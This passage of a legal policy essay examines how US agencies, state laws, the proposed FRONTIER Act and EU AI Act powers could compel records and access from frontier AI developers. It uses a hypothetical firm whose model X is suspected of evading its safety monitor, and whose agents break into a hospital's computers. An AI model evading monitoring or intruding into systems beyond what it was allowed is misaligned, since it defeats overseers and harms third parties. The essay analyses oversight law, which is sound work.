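The claim about editorial choice depends on whether training a model resembles editing a newspaper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said a social media platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A developer that writes rules for how its model should discuss immigration is arguably doing something similar. But in 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's chatbot output as protected speech.

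Even if a court accepted the comparison, the developer might not be able to withhold the records. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), a retired army officer sued the makers of a television programme for libel, and the Supreme Court let his lawyers ask the producer what he had thought and discussed while editing it. The officer needed that evidence because he had to prove that the makers knew their statements were false or had serious doubts about them. An agency investigating whether a developer lied about its tests would need similar evidence.

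### Could officials use a demand as punishment?

An official can send a demand with little effort, but answering it can cost a company millions of dollars. A demand can also frighten customers and investors before anybody proves anything. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models, and a federal judge in California found that this was probably retaliation for the company's public stance. The department did not use a subpoena, but officials who want to punish a company could easily use one.

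The FTC is also less independent of the White House than it used to be. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), which arose from the President's dismissal of an FTC commissioner, the Supreme Court strengthened his control over such officials. Bea cited the case in *QueerDoc* to support the idea that executive officers "exercise the President's power, not their own". FTC commissioners now have less protection if they decline to investigate a developer the President is angry with.

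Suppose Northlake's chief executive testifies against a White House plan for AI, and a presidential adviser posts that Northlake "will regret this". Three weeks later the FTC demands ten years of Northlake's messages with journalists and members of Congress, but sends no demand to Northlake's competitors. Those facts would probably satisfy *Clarke*, since the threat, the timing and the odd choice of records all suggest retaliation.

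Suppose Northlake's agents had broken into a hospital's computers the week before the demand, and the FTC asked for the logs. The adviser's post would look just as bad, but the FTC would have an obvious reason to investigate. In a retaliation case, the government can often win by showing that it would have acted the same way without the protected speech. A developer that has had a serious incident will therefore find retaliation hard to prove, even if some officials welcomed the excuse. At least on the public evidence, a retaliation claim against the FTC's 2026 demands would be weak, because the agency sent them to both OpenAI and Anthropic after widely reported safety failures.

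Agencies reply that if judges looked hard at motives, every company would accuse the agency of a bad one. The FTC warned in the Media Matters case that the injunction could damage government investigations more generally. Recent cases lend some support to this concern. The Justice Department subpoenaed QueerDoc in June 2025, and 14 months later the courts had still not decided whether the demand was too broad. Media Matters kept its documents from the FTC for 11 months, until the agency gave up. In that time, an AI developer could release several new models, and the engineers who remember an incident might leave.

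But Whitehead's first ruling and the appeal took up most of the 14 months in *QueerDoc*. Questioning officials added no delay, because he held no evidentiary hearing and heard no witnesses. A stricter test of motive would shorten such cases only if it also discouraged companies from raising the issue, including companies with good evidence.

Judges can limit the harm from delay and still consider the agency's motive. Northlake's fear of retaliation gives it a reason to withhold its messages with members of Congress, but hardly any reason to withhold the logs of the hospital break-in. A judge could order it to produce the logs at once and rule on the messages later. If Northlake claimed that the whole investigation was a sham, the judge could have it deposit the logs with the court, as the Texas judge did with the hospital's records. The FTC would have to wait to read them, but Northlake could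 not lose or delete them in the meantime.

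## When can a developer get before a judge, and what does refusal cost meanwhile?

A developer that refuses an FTC civil investigative demand (CID) usually pays no penalty unless it later disobeys a judge's order. But it usually cannot choose when to see a judge, because the FTC decides whether and when to go to court. Courts make recipients wait largely because they face no penalty in the meantime. That justification would weaken if Congress penalized companies for each day they refused.

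### From the demand to a court order

The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026. The first three rows below show the standard deadlines under *Nonadjudicative Procedures* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), assuming the FTC served the demands that day.

| Step | Time allowed | Date for an October 14 demand |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting with FTC staff | 14 days after receipt | October 28 |
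| Petition to quash | 20 days after service, or by the demand's own deadline if that is earlier | November 3 |
| Commission's ruling | 40 days after the petition | December 13 |
| Compliance, if the petition fails | A new date that the Commission sets | Varies |
| Enforcement action | Any time after the new date passes | No fixed date |
| Judge's ruling | No general deadline | No fixed date |
| Notice of appeal | 60 days after the judge's order | No fixed date |

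FTC officials can extend the first two deadlines, so a company that had filed nothing by November 3 may still have been negotiating. The company has to prepare its case before the meeting, because the Commission will normally consider only the objections raised there. It must also bring people who understand its records and computer systems.

The petition can't exceed 5,000 words, not counting evidence. FTC staff can respond without showing the company their answer. The petition and the ruling become public, except for any confidential parts, so a company that objects may reveal an investigation that wasn't public.

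Filing a petition pauses the compliance deadline for the parts of the demand that the company challenges. Under the U.S. Code, the company must still comply with the rest. The FTC shortened the petition stage in 2012. Previously, one commissioner ruled first, and the company could then ask the full Commission to review the decision. The FTC replaced this two-step process and tightened its own deadlines, according to the Federal Register's *Rules of Practice* (2012).

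The court stage can take far longer. In *ACICS*, the CFPB sent its demand in August 2015 and rejected the recipient's petition that October. The trial judge ruled in April 2016 and the D.C. Circuit in April 2017, 20 months after the demand. In *Texaco*, more than five years passed between the subpoenas and the full D.C. Circuit's ruling. Most disputes end sooner, but these cases show how long a determined company with good lawyers can draw one out.

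An appeal does not automatically suspend the judge's order. Unless the company asks for a stay and gets one, it must comply or risk being held in contempt and fined daily. In 2023, a judge fined Twitter $350,000 for handing over data from Donald Trump's account three days late. The fine started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily, so the fine for the tenth day alone would have been $25.6 million. That case involved a search warrant, but judges can also use such fines to enforce a subpoena.

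### Why the company usually has to wait

The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reisman v. Caplin* (1964). The IRS had summoned an accounting firm's papers about a married couple. The couple's lawyers, who had hired the accountants, sued to stop the IRS, arguing that the papers were part of the lawyers' trial preparation.

The Court dismissed the suit because the lawyers could raise the same objections later. If the accountants refused to comply, the IRS would have to ask a judge to enforce the summons, and the judge could consider any proper defence. The lawyers argued that refusing was too dangerous because ignoring a summons was a crime. The Court answered that the government could not prosecute a witness for refusing if he challenged the summons in good faith.

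In *Anheuser-Busch, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (1966), the Eighth Circuit took a similar approach to the FTC Act, which then made it an offence to refuse the agency's lawful demands. Congress has since limited the offence to disobeying a court order.

The federal government still takes this position. In a brief quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, it told the Supreme Court that Congress had generally "left recipients free to refuse compliance until courts order otherwise". Cato objects that these demands usually order compliance and threaten contempt, so many people don't realise that they can refuse. A small evaluator might not realise it either, though a frontier developer's lawyers will.

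A company can sometimes go to court first. Congress can allow this by statute, as it has for the Justice Department's antitrust CIDs. A recipient can petition a federal judge within 20 days, and the time for compliance stops running while the judge considers the petition. A recipient may also be able to sue at once if a demand is already discouraging people from supporting the recipient, as in *First Choice*.

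*Reisman* also allows a challenge by someone whose papers another company holds. If the accountants had planned to comply voluntarily, the Court said, an affected person could have asked a judge to stop them until a court ordered compliance. A developer might try this if METR were about to give the FTC the developer's confidential records. In 1971 the Court limited this option for people with no protectable interest in the records, but a developer could point to its trade secrets.

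A company also has a strong argument for suing first if a statute punishes refusal before any judge has heard its objections.

### Penalties that keep people out of court

In 1907 Minnesota lowered its maximum railway fares and made it a crime to charge more, with a fine of up to $5,000 and up to five years in prison. To test the law in the usual way, by breaking it, a railway needed an employee willing to risk prison. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the penalties were unconstitutional, whether or not the fares were reasonable, because they deterred companies from challenging the law.

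The Court has applied this rule cautiously. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), a paper company had refused to complete an FTC special report and owed $100 for each day of default. The Court upheld the penalty. The company had 30 days after the notice of default before the penalty began, and it did not use that time to ask a court for protection. But the Court suggested that judges could step in if a company faced ruinous penalties while it tested a doubtful order in good faith. By 2025, inflation adjustments had raised the daily penalty to about $700, or about $42,000 over 60 days.

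*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) applied a similar idea to searches of business records. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the owner must first have a chance to obtain "precompliance review before a neutral decisionmaker". This review can be quick and simple. Under the method the Court suggested, as described by JD Supra, an officer who is refused can write an administrative subpoena on the spot, without probable cause, and the owner can then ask a neutral official to quash it. An officer who suspects that the owner will alter the register can guard it until the hearing.

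The Court recognised exceptions for emergencies and for a few closely regulated industries. According to the EFF, it had found only four such industries in 45 years: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running car junkyards. These industries had a history of close regulation, and frontier AI has very little, though a government lawyer could argue that it is at least as dangerous as a junkyard.

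An FTC CID easily satisfies *Patel*, because a judge hears the company's objections before the company faces any penalty. Some state demands are more doubtful. The Texas attorney general sent an aircraft parts maker, Spirit AeroSystems, a request to examine its records. The Fifth Circuit (2025) explained that a company that refused could lose its registration and the responsible manager could face a criminal charge, but the statute had no provision for going to a judge first. A trial judge relied on *Patel* to bar the attorney general from enforcing such requests. In a separate 2025 case, the Texas Supreme Court interpreted the statute to let recipients object in court before complying, which removed much of the problem.

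### Sixty days at $1 million a day

Suppose a new AI statute sets a penalty of $1 million for each day a developer refuses a demand, a figure that appears in the FRONTIER Act. Northlake objects that a demand would expose its trade secrets. The agency takes 40 days to reject the objection, and a judge takes another 20 to rule.

| How the penalty works | Cost if Northlake loses and then complies | Cost if Northlake wins |
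|---|---|---|
| It grows from the first day, with no exceptions | $60 million | Nothing, if the judge cancels it |
| A stay protects Northlake until the agency rules | $20 million | Nothing |
| A stay protects Northlake until the judge rules | Nothing | Nothing |
| It grows from the first day, but a judge can excuse a reasonable objection | From nothing to $60 million | Nothing |

Without a stay, Northlake risks a $60 million penalty if it refuses to hand over the records. If it thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, its expected penalty is 60% of that, or $36 million. It will give up a fairly good objection unless keeping the records secret is worth more than $36 million to it.

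The penalty's effect also depends on the company's size. If Northlake has annual revenue of $500 million, $60 million is about 44 days' revenue, but it is less than half a day's for a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion. The larger company could afford to test the demand, and might treat the penalty as a reasonable price for delay.

Sixty days is also an optimistic estimate. In *ACICS*, about 18 months passed between the agency's rejection of the petition and the appeals court's ruling. At $1 million a day, the penalty for that period alone would be about $550 million, more than the smaller company earns in a year.

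A penalty raises a constitutional problem under *Ex parte Young* when a company can't get a ruling before the penalty becomes severe, and would have to pay it even if it had good reason to object. A large total is not enough by itself. The first row of the table has both defects, unless Northlake can sue at once and ask for a stay. The second is also vulnerable, because the penalty would start when the agency itself rejected the objection, before any judge had seen it.

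The fourth arrangement would probably survive. In *General Electric Co. v. Jackson* (2010), GE challenged a law that let the EPA order it to clean up toxic waste, with fines of up to $37,500 a day for refusing. GE could not sue before the agency went to court. The D.C. Circuit upheld the scheme because only a judge could impose the fines, and only on a company that had refused wilfully and without sufficient cause. But a good-faith exception leaves more uncertainty than a stay, because Northlake wouldn't know whether its objection was reasonable enough until a judge ruled.

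### Who may impose the penalty

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of civil cases that English courts of law once heard. The SEC had used an in-house process to fine George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 for securities fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury, mainly because a civil penalty is meant to punish. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) notes Justice Sotomayor's warning, in her *Jarkesy* dissent, that the decision threatened more than 200 statutes.

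The U.S. Supreme Court limited that threat in *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026). Without a jury, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. The companies paid and then argued that *Jarkesy* made the process unconstitutional.

Eight justices rejected that argument. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the orders did not really require anyone to pay. If a company ignored one, the government had to sue, and a jury would decide the whole case from scratch. Meanwhile, the company owed no interest, the FCC could not seize its property, and the agency could not hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could take its penalties directly from a person's wages.

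The companies also complained that an outstanding order would damage their reputations while they waited for a trial. Roberts replied that any lawsuit or criminal charge can do the same. But he accepted the principle that the government may not make a constitutional right "too costly" to exercise.

Congress could apply the FCC's arrangement to AI developers. A regulator could announce that Northlake owed $60 million for refusing a demand, and the Justice Department would then have to prove the case to a jury before collecting the money. A penalty that kept growing until trial would be legally riskier, because the Court stressed that the FCC's fines cost a company nothing extra while it waited for trial.

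It is less certain that *Jarkesy* requires a jury for this kind of penalty. The Court relied mainly on the penalty's purpose, which would favour Northlake, but it also compared securities fraud with common-law fraud. Refusing to answer a regulator has no equally obvious common-law counterpart. A cautious drafter would still provide for a jury.

A judge can order production without a jury. The judge can also enforce that order with daily fines without a jury, because the company can stop the fines by obeying. A jury would be needed only to decide whether Northlake owed a penalty for its earlier refusal, so a jury trial would not have to delay the records.

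### Can the commissioners be neutral?

FTC commissioners judge objections to investigations that they authorised themselves, but until recently they had some protection from the President. The BBC notes that the Commission typically has five members, with no more than three from the President's party, and Congress had allowed a president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

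President Trump dismissed both Democratic FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. According to NOTUS, their termination letters said that keeping them was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities". Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not restrict the President's power to remove FTC commissioners. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove the people who use it on his behalf.

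The President can now dismiss an FTC commissioner because he disagrees with their vote on whether to quash or enforce a demand. This doesn't invalidate FTC demands, because a judge still decides whether a company must comply, but it makes the Commission's ruling a poor substitute for the judge's. If a statute started a penalty as soon as the Commission rejected a petition to quash, a developer could argue with some force that it had never had the neutral decision-maker that *Patel* requires.

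The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority vote. If three of five commissioners belong to the President's party, requiring four votes would give the other party a veto. But a president could leave the other party's seats empty, and the agency might then be unable to act. Letting the company go straight to a judge would be simpler.

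### When the order comes too late

Suppose the FTC demands Northlake's tests of model X because it suspects that X is evading its monitor. Northlake releases a new model every six months. If the case moves as slowly as *ACICS*, Northlake will have replaced its model three times before the appeal ends.

The records could still prove that Northlake's safety report was false when customers read it, and they could be relevant to the newer models, which may share X's training data or monitoring software. But an order in 2028 can't prevent anything that X does in 2026. A regulator that wants to punish deception can tolerate much more delay than one that must decide whether a model is safe to keep running.

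A full stay gives Northlake an incentive to raise even a weak objection, since doing so would cost only lawyers' fees and could keep the test results secret until X was obsolete. The agency also has to make sure the evidence is preserved. Under the FTC's rules, a company can stop preserving records for an investigation after twelve months without a written communication from staff, even if the FTC has not told it that the case is over. Other laws may still require the company to keep the records, but FTC staff would be unwise to rely on that.

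Hurried review has its own risks. An agency can send a 50-page demand that its staff have prepared for months, and the company may need weeks just to locate the records. If a judge wrongly orders Northlake to hand over model weights, winning later will be of limited use. The Supreme Court held in *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992) that a court can still order the government to return or destroy records after a recipient has complied. Such an order would help with a confidential memo, but it couldn't retrieve weights stolen from the agency.

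### How to make review faster

The easiest delay to cut is the one before a dispute reaches a judge. The FTC's rules allow 20 days to file a petition and 40 for the Commission to decide it, so this stage can take 60 days. An AI statute could keep the meeting with staff, which often settles disputes cheaply, but send any remaining objections straight to court, as Congress did for antitrust CIDs.

Congress could also set deadlines for the judge. It has done this for secret orders that require communications companies to help with foreign intelligence surveillance. If a company challenges one, a judge has five days to reject a frivolous objection and normally 30 days to decide a serious one. Under the same deadlines, Northlake could get a ruling about 50 days after service, even if it took the full 20 days to file. Under the FTC's current process, the Commission might not have ruled by then.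 Nobody can punish a judge for missing a deadline. A rushed judge may also defer to the agency even more than usual, so the statute should allow extensions for demands that cover unusually large amounts of material.

A judge can also rule on urgent records first, as in a retaliation dispute. The judge could order Northlake to produce its monitor tests within a week, but only to preserve its weights while the court considers its objection to handing them over. Similarly, the officer in *Patel* could guard the hotel register until the hearing.

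Penalties could discourage weak objections without deterring good ones. The statute could suspend the $1 million daily penalty until the judge rules, then let the judge impose it for the days before the ruling only if the objection had no reasonable basis. Northlake could then safely contest a demand for its weights. If it invented an objection to keep its test results secret for 60 days, it could still owe $60 million, though a jury might have to decide whether it does.

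## Would a subpoena power do more than audits, reporting duties and inspection?

A subpoena is most useful when an agency already suspects something and wants proof. An agency that has never heard of a model will not demand its test transcripts, so a judge will have no demand to enforce. Reports, audits and inspections can reveal more when nobody outside the company has a reason to ask.

### Knowing that a model exists

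Kwon and Casper argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that regulators are likely to miss the models that developers keep for their own use. Regulators can learn about a model on the market from customers who complain about it, researchers who test it and journalists who write about it, but they have none of these sources for a model that only employees use. Internal models may also be riskier, because developers often run versions that comply with any request, and may let these versions read private code or start training runs.

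Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. A regulator normally has to establish that a law covers an activity before it can compel information about it, but for an internal model, the company holds the facts that would settle the question, such as how much computing power it used in training. A power to obtain documents on request does not help officials who don't know what to request or from whom.

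US subpoena law partly solves this problem. Under *Oklahoma Press*, an agency can demand records to find out whether its law covers a business. An AI regulator with a similar power could ask every known developer to list the models it had trained above a certain size and explain what its staff used them for. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so the regulator would already know of most of those companies. Kwon and Casper's argument is stronger for a developer the regulator doesn't know about.

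But the list would soon be out of date. Suppose Northlake answered in January, then spent February training an internal version of model X on the company's own code and connecting it to other models. By March the system might have abilities nobody had tested in January. The agency could send a new demand every month, but it would be running a reporting system without the staff or rules for one, and Northlake could argue that the repeated demands were too burdensome. A reporting duty would bring in the same information without a new demand each time. It makes sense for reporting to come first, so that the agency can use subpoenas to check what developers report.

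### What the states require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large frontier developers to give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Kwon and Casper, who compared the two laws in January 2026, point out that developers don't have to include the test data, methods or incident logs behind them. Neither law gives officials a technical way to check the summaries.

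The laws also leave important decisions to the company. A developer must review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The developer sets its own criteria for when a changed model needs new disclosures. Northlake could treat each of its February changes to model X as too small to need them, even if together the changes made a large difference.

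New York will require developers to register with its new office, so the office will have a list of companies but not of their internal models. California has no register, but SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. An employee who comes forward could be more useful to an investigator than many summaries, because she can say which document to ask for.

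Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying with the law, as Charnock and colleagues note. An auditor can compare a company's published safety framework with what its staff do.

Suppose Northlake tells California in a quarterly summary that model X made no serious attempt to evade its monitor. The attorney general could learn from the summary about tests he might not otherwise know existed, and he would have a reason to subpoena the test records and a period to specify. Without the subpoena, he would have to rely on Northlake's account of the results.

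### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would create a federal system of reports and audits but contains no subpoena power. How much the government could see would depend on the developer's size.

A developer would count as large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, report serious incidents within 72 hours and normally send a summary of internal risks every three months. It would also have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it was following its own safety framework. The auditor would have access to any staff, systems and unredacted records reasonably necessary for the job.

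Officials would see less than the auditor. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could ask only for a copy of the audit report with the developer's redactions. Another provision would require the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it published in redacted form, so the bill seems to contradict itself. Neither provision would give officials the test transcripts that the auditor read.

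A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its safeguards were good enough, including for models it used only internally. The verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. Under section 5(n), the developer and the verifier would have to give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access, on request, to the unredacted report and its "supporting materials".

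Section 5(n) is the closest thing in the bill to a subpoena, but the bill sets no fine for violating it. Section 5(p) allows fines of up to $1 million a day for violating any of seven other subsections, including the private verifier's right of access. A developer could therefore be fined for withholding records from its verifier, but not for refusing to show the same records to the government.

The omission looks like a drafting mistake. The list leaves out subsection (l), which requires developers to keep supporting materials for five years, but includes subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and imposes no duties on developers. The drafters may have reordered the subsections without updating the list.

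Officials could still enforce section 5(n). The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had signed up, could seek an injunction to make a developer comply with any part of section 5. A developer that defied the injunction would be in contempt, as with a subpoena. But the bill does not explain how a developer should object to a request or what test the judge should apply. The Under Secretary could not go to court alone, so an official who wanted the records would first have to persuade an attorney general to sue.

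The term "supporting materials" could also cause disputes, because the bill does not define it. It plainly covers a transcript the verifier relied on, but probably not one the verifier never requested or a manager's messages about the result. Officials would therefore see roughly what the verifier chose to look at. With a subpoena, they could ask for the messages directly and question the manager under oath.

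But the bill would also let the Under Secretary order a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce an earlier finding or to examine a model after a serious incident. A subpoena can't require this, and the FTC has no clear power to order new tests.

The bill's subpoena power would not help with Northlake, whose annual revenue of $500 million would total about $1.5 billion over three years, well below the $5 billion threshold. The bill also covers only developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Under Secretary could raise that figure but not lower it, so a company that learned to train dangerous models with less computing might escape the law.

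The bill would also stop states from enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. It would exempt generally applicable laws, so a subpoena under an ordinary consumer protection law would probably survive. Whether California could still enforce SB 53 would depend on how a court interpreted "new". California's best argument for obtaining records about an internal model relies on SB 53, so the bill could remove one of the strongest existing ways to get those records without creating a federal subpoena to replace it.

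### Two other bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights from developers of advanced AI for a testing programme. As written, the bill goes further than the FRONTIER Act because officials could test the model themselves.

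Kwon and Casper find a serious weakness in how the bill would enforce the duty to cooperate. It would bar a developer that didn't comply from deploying its model, but it defines deployment as releasing the model outside the company's custody. A company that never planned to release a model would lose nothing from the ban. They think such a company could breach the duty for years while running a powerful internal system, unless a whistleblower came forward or the company eventually released the model.

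The TRAIN Act would create a subpoena power, but for copyright owners instead of regulators. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained a model on her work could ask a federal court clerk to subpoena records identifying the works used. No judge would need to approve the subpoena. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that the developer had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

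These subpoenas would reveal whether a novel was in a training set, but almost nothing about whether the model was safe. The bill's sanction is more relevant to a safety regulator. If Northlake refused to produce the results of a test of its monitor, a similar statute could let a judge presume in a later case that the test had gone badly. This would discourage refusal without the need for a daily fine. The presumption would be unfair if Northlake had a reasonable privilege claim, so the judge should rule on any such claim first.

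### Examining a developer like a bank

Federal law lets examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, even when they don't suspect a violation. According to Charnock and colleagues, the office keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant.

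Bank examiners can ask follow-up questions the same day and notice problems that nobody has written down. Banks rarely refuse them, because a bank needs its charter and has to deal with the same regulator for years. AI developers have no charter to lose. The FRONTIER Act would require them to file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model, but the Under Secretary could not reject a statement that was complete and truthful.

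Good access does not guarantee good supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its Federal Reserve supervisors, who had found many of its weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time. An AI regulator with staff stationed at every developer could make the same mistake, especially if those staff depended on the developer's engineers to explain what they were seeing.

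In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New York's attorney general could sue national banks for breaking state fair-lending law but could not issue his own subpoenas to them. The Court treated those subpoenas as supervision, which federal law reserved for the banks' federal regulator, rather than ordinary law enforcement. If Congress created a federal supervisor for AI developers and gave it similarly exclusive powers, state attorneys general could lose the subpoenas they now use.

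### Could officials inspect without a warrant?

The exception for closely regulated industries, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Patel*, lets officials search some businesses without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers asked Joseph Burger, who took cars apart at his Brooklyn junkyard, for his licence and the required record of vehicles and parts on the premises. He had neither. The officers searched the yard without a warrant, as a state law allowed, and found stolen vehicles.

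The Court upheld the search by six votes to three. It required that the government have a substantial interest in regulating the industry and that warrantless inspections be necessary to make the regulation work. The statute also had to substitute for a warrant by telling owners that inspections would happen and limiting when, where and what officials could search. Justice Brennan argued in dissent that the New York law did little of this, and that the police had used an administrative inspection to look for evidence of a crime.

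Frontier AI's short regulatory history weighs against treating it as a closely regulated industry, but perhaps not decisively. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which concerned mines, the Court said a long history of regulation could not be the only test, because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could then never qualify. The Court later refused to treat hotels as closely regulated in *Patel*, stressing that running a hotel is not inherently dangerous. A government lawyer could use both cases to argue that frontier AI should be treated like mines and nuclear plants.

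The argument for inspecting AI developers without a warrant is premature while most of the law requires only reports and published frameworks. It would become stronger if Congress required licences and set detailed safety rules, but the government would still have to explain why it could not get a warrant first. A developer can delete logs as quickly as a dealer can move stolen cars, but a judge can issue a warrant without telling the developer.

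Congress could take the safer route of requiring a warrant when a developer refuses an inspection. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court required workplace safety inspectors to get a warrant when an owner refused entry, but it allowed them to get one without suspecting that particular business if they showed that they had chosen it under a neutral plan. An AI regulator might therefore plan to inspect every developer above a certain size twice a year and get a warrant for any that refused.

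A surprise inspection would probably achieve less at an AI developer than at a junkyard, because inspectors cannot learn much by looking at servers. They would need accounts, permissions and someone to explain the software. Charnock and colleagues note that truly unannounced reviews are hard to arrange for similar reasons. A surprise visit would be most useful for securing logs before anyone could change them.

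### Evaluators who enter by agreement

Embedded evaluators can do much of what a bank examiner does, but only if the developer lets them in. They work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and can test live systems, interview staff and read internal records. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they found gaps in what they had received, OpenAI agreed to further visits, for a total of six days, but they still could not query the model involved.

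Anthropic's chief executive has promised evaluators ongoing access, and OpenAI's has promised them employee-like access. A developer that makes such a promise voluntarily can narrow or withdraw it. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be more willing to invite a review when they expect a good result. They suggest that an agreement could even let a developer pull out before the evaluators publish. Such a clause might persuade a cautious company to take part, but readers could then infer almost nothing from the absence of a bad report.

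To reduce these problems, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay in place continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board. They want evaluators to eventually refer some of these concerns to a government body. An official who received such a referral would know which records to subpoena.

Subpoenas could also lead developers to let evaluators see less, because any worrying note an evaluator takes might end up with the FTC or in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues expect this problem mainly while embedded assessments are voluntary, because a company that invites scrutiny takes on legal risks that its competitors avoid. Congress could remove most of that disadvantage by requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators. A blanket ban on subpoenaing evaluators' notes would be a worse solution, because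 those notes might be the only record of something the developer later denied.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union's AI Act combines several of these approaches for general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, much like the meeting that FTC rules require.

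If the documents are not enough, or the AI Office wants to investigate a serious risk, *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access can cover source code, model weights, the computers that run the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The European Commission can also order a developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing, which would stop the company from working out what they suspected.

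A US subpoena does not give an agency the AI Office's power to test a model. If the FTC wanted to know whether model X still evaded its monitor, it could demand Northlake's old test results, while the AI Office could run the test again.

If a developer refuses, the European Commission can fine it under *Article 101* up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 25 times what it would owe after refusing for 60 days at $1 million a day. Before the fine, the company gets a hearing only from the Commission itself, which must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine only after the Commission imposes it, whereas US agencies usually need a judge much earlier.

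*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. By October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered these incidents.

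Internal models are also harder to oversee under the EU's rules. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model on the EU market. Kwon and Casper think they would also cover most models that a company builds into a system for its own use in the EU, but no court has confirmed this. Their argument would be much weaker for a model that employees used only in San Francisco. Under the EU's code of practice, developers must submit their most detailed safety reports only when they place a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures.

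The AI Office also needs staff who can use its powers well, because a right to inspect model weights is of little use if nobody is free to study them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise needed to oversee AI agents. They also think that occasional checks are poorly suited to systems whose behaviour changes as they work.

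### Which power answers which question

| Route | What it can reveal | How fast | Who can refuse | What protects the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative subpoena | Existing records and testimony on a subject the agency names | Weeks if the company cooperates, possibly years if it doesn't | The recipient, until a judge orders compliance | Court review, privilege and confidentiality laws |
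| State reporting duties | The company's own summary of its risks | Every three months, or within days of an incident | Nobody lawfully, but the company chooses the wording | Confidential filing |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | Unredacted records, staff and systems | At least every six months | The developer, at the risk of daily penalties | Security rules and redacted public reports |
| Bank-style examination | Almost anything about the business | Continuously at the largest banks | In practice, hardly anyone | Strict confidentiality |
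| Embedded evaluators | Live systems and weaknesses nobody has recorded | Quickly, once they are inside | The developer | A negotiated contract |
| EU powers | Documents, answers and the model itself | By a deadline the European Commission sets | The developer, at the risk of a fine | A hearing, then court review of any fine |

A subpoena is the best of these tools for learning what managers knew. An auditor checking a safety framework has little reason to read a chief executive's messages, and might have no right to. An agency can subpoena former employees, contractors and cloud providers, whom the developer doesn't control. It can also investigate harms too small to count as catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act or SB 53.

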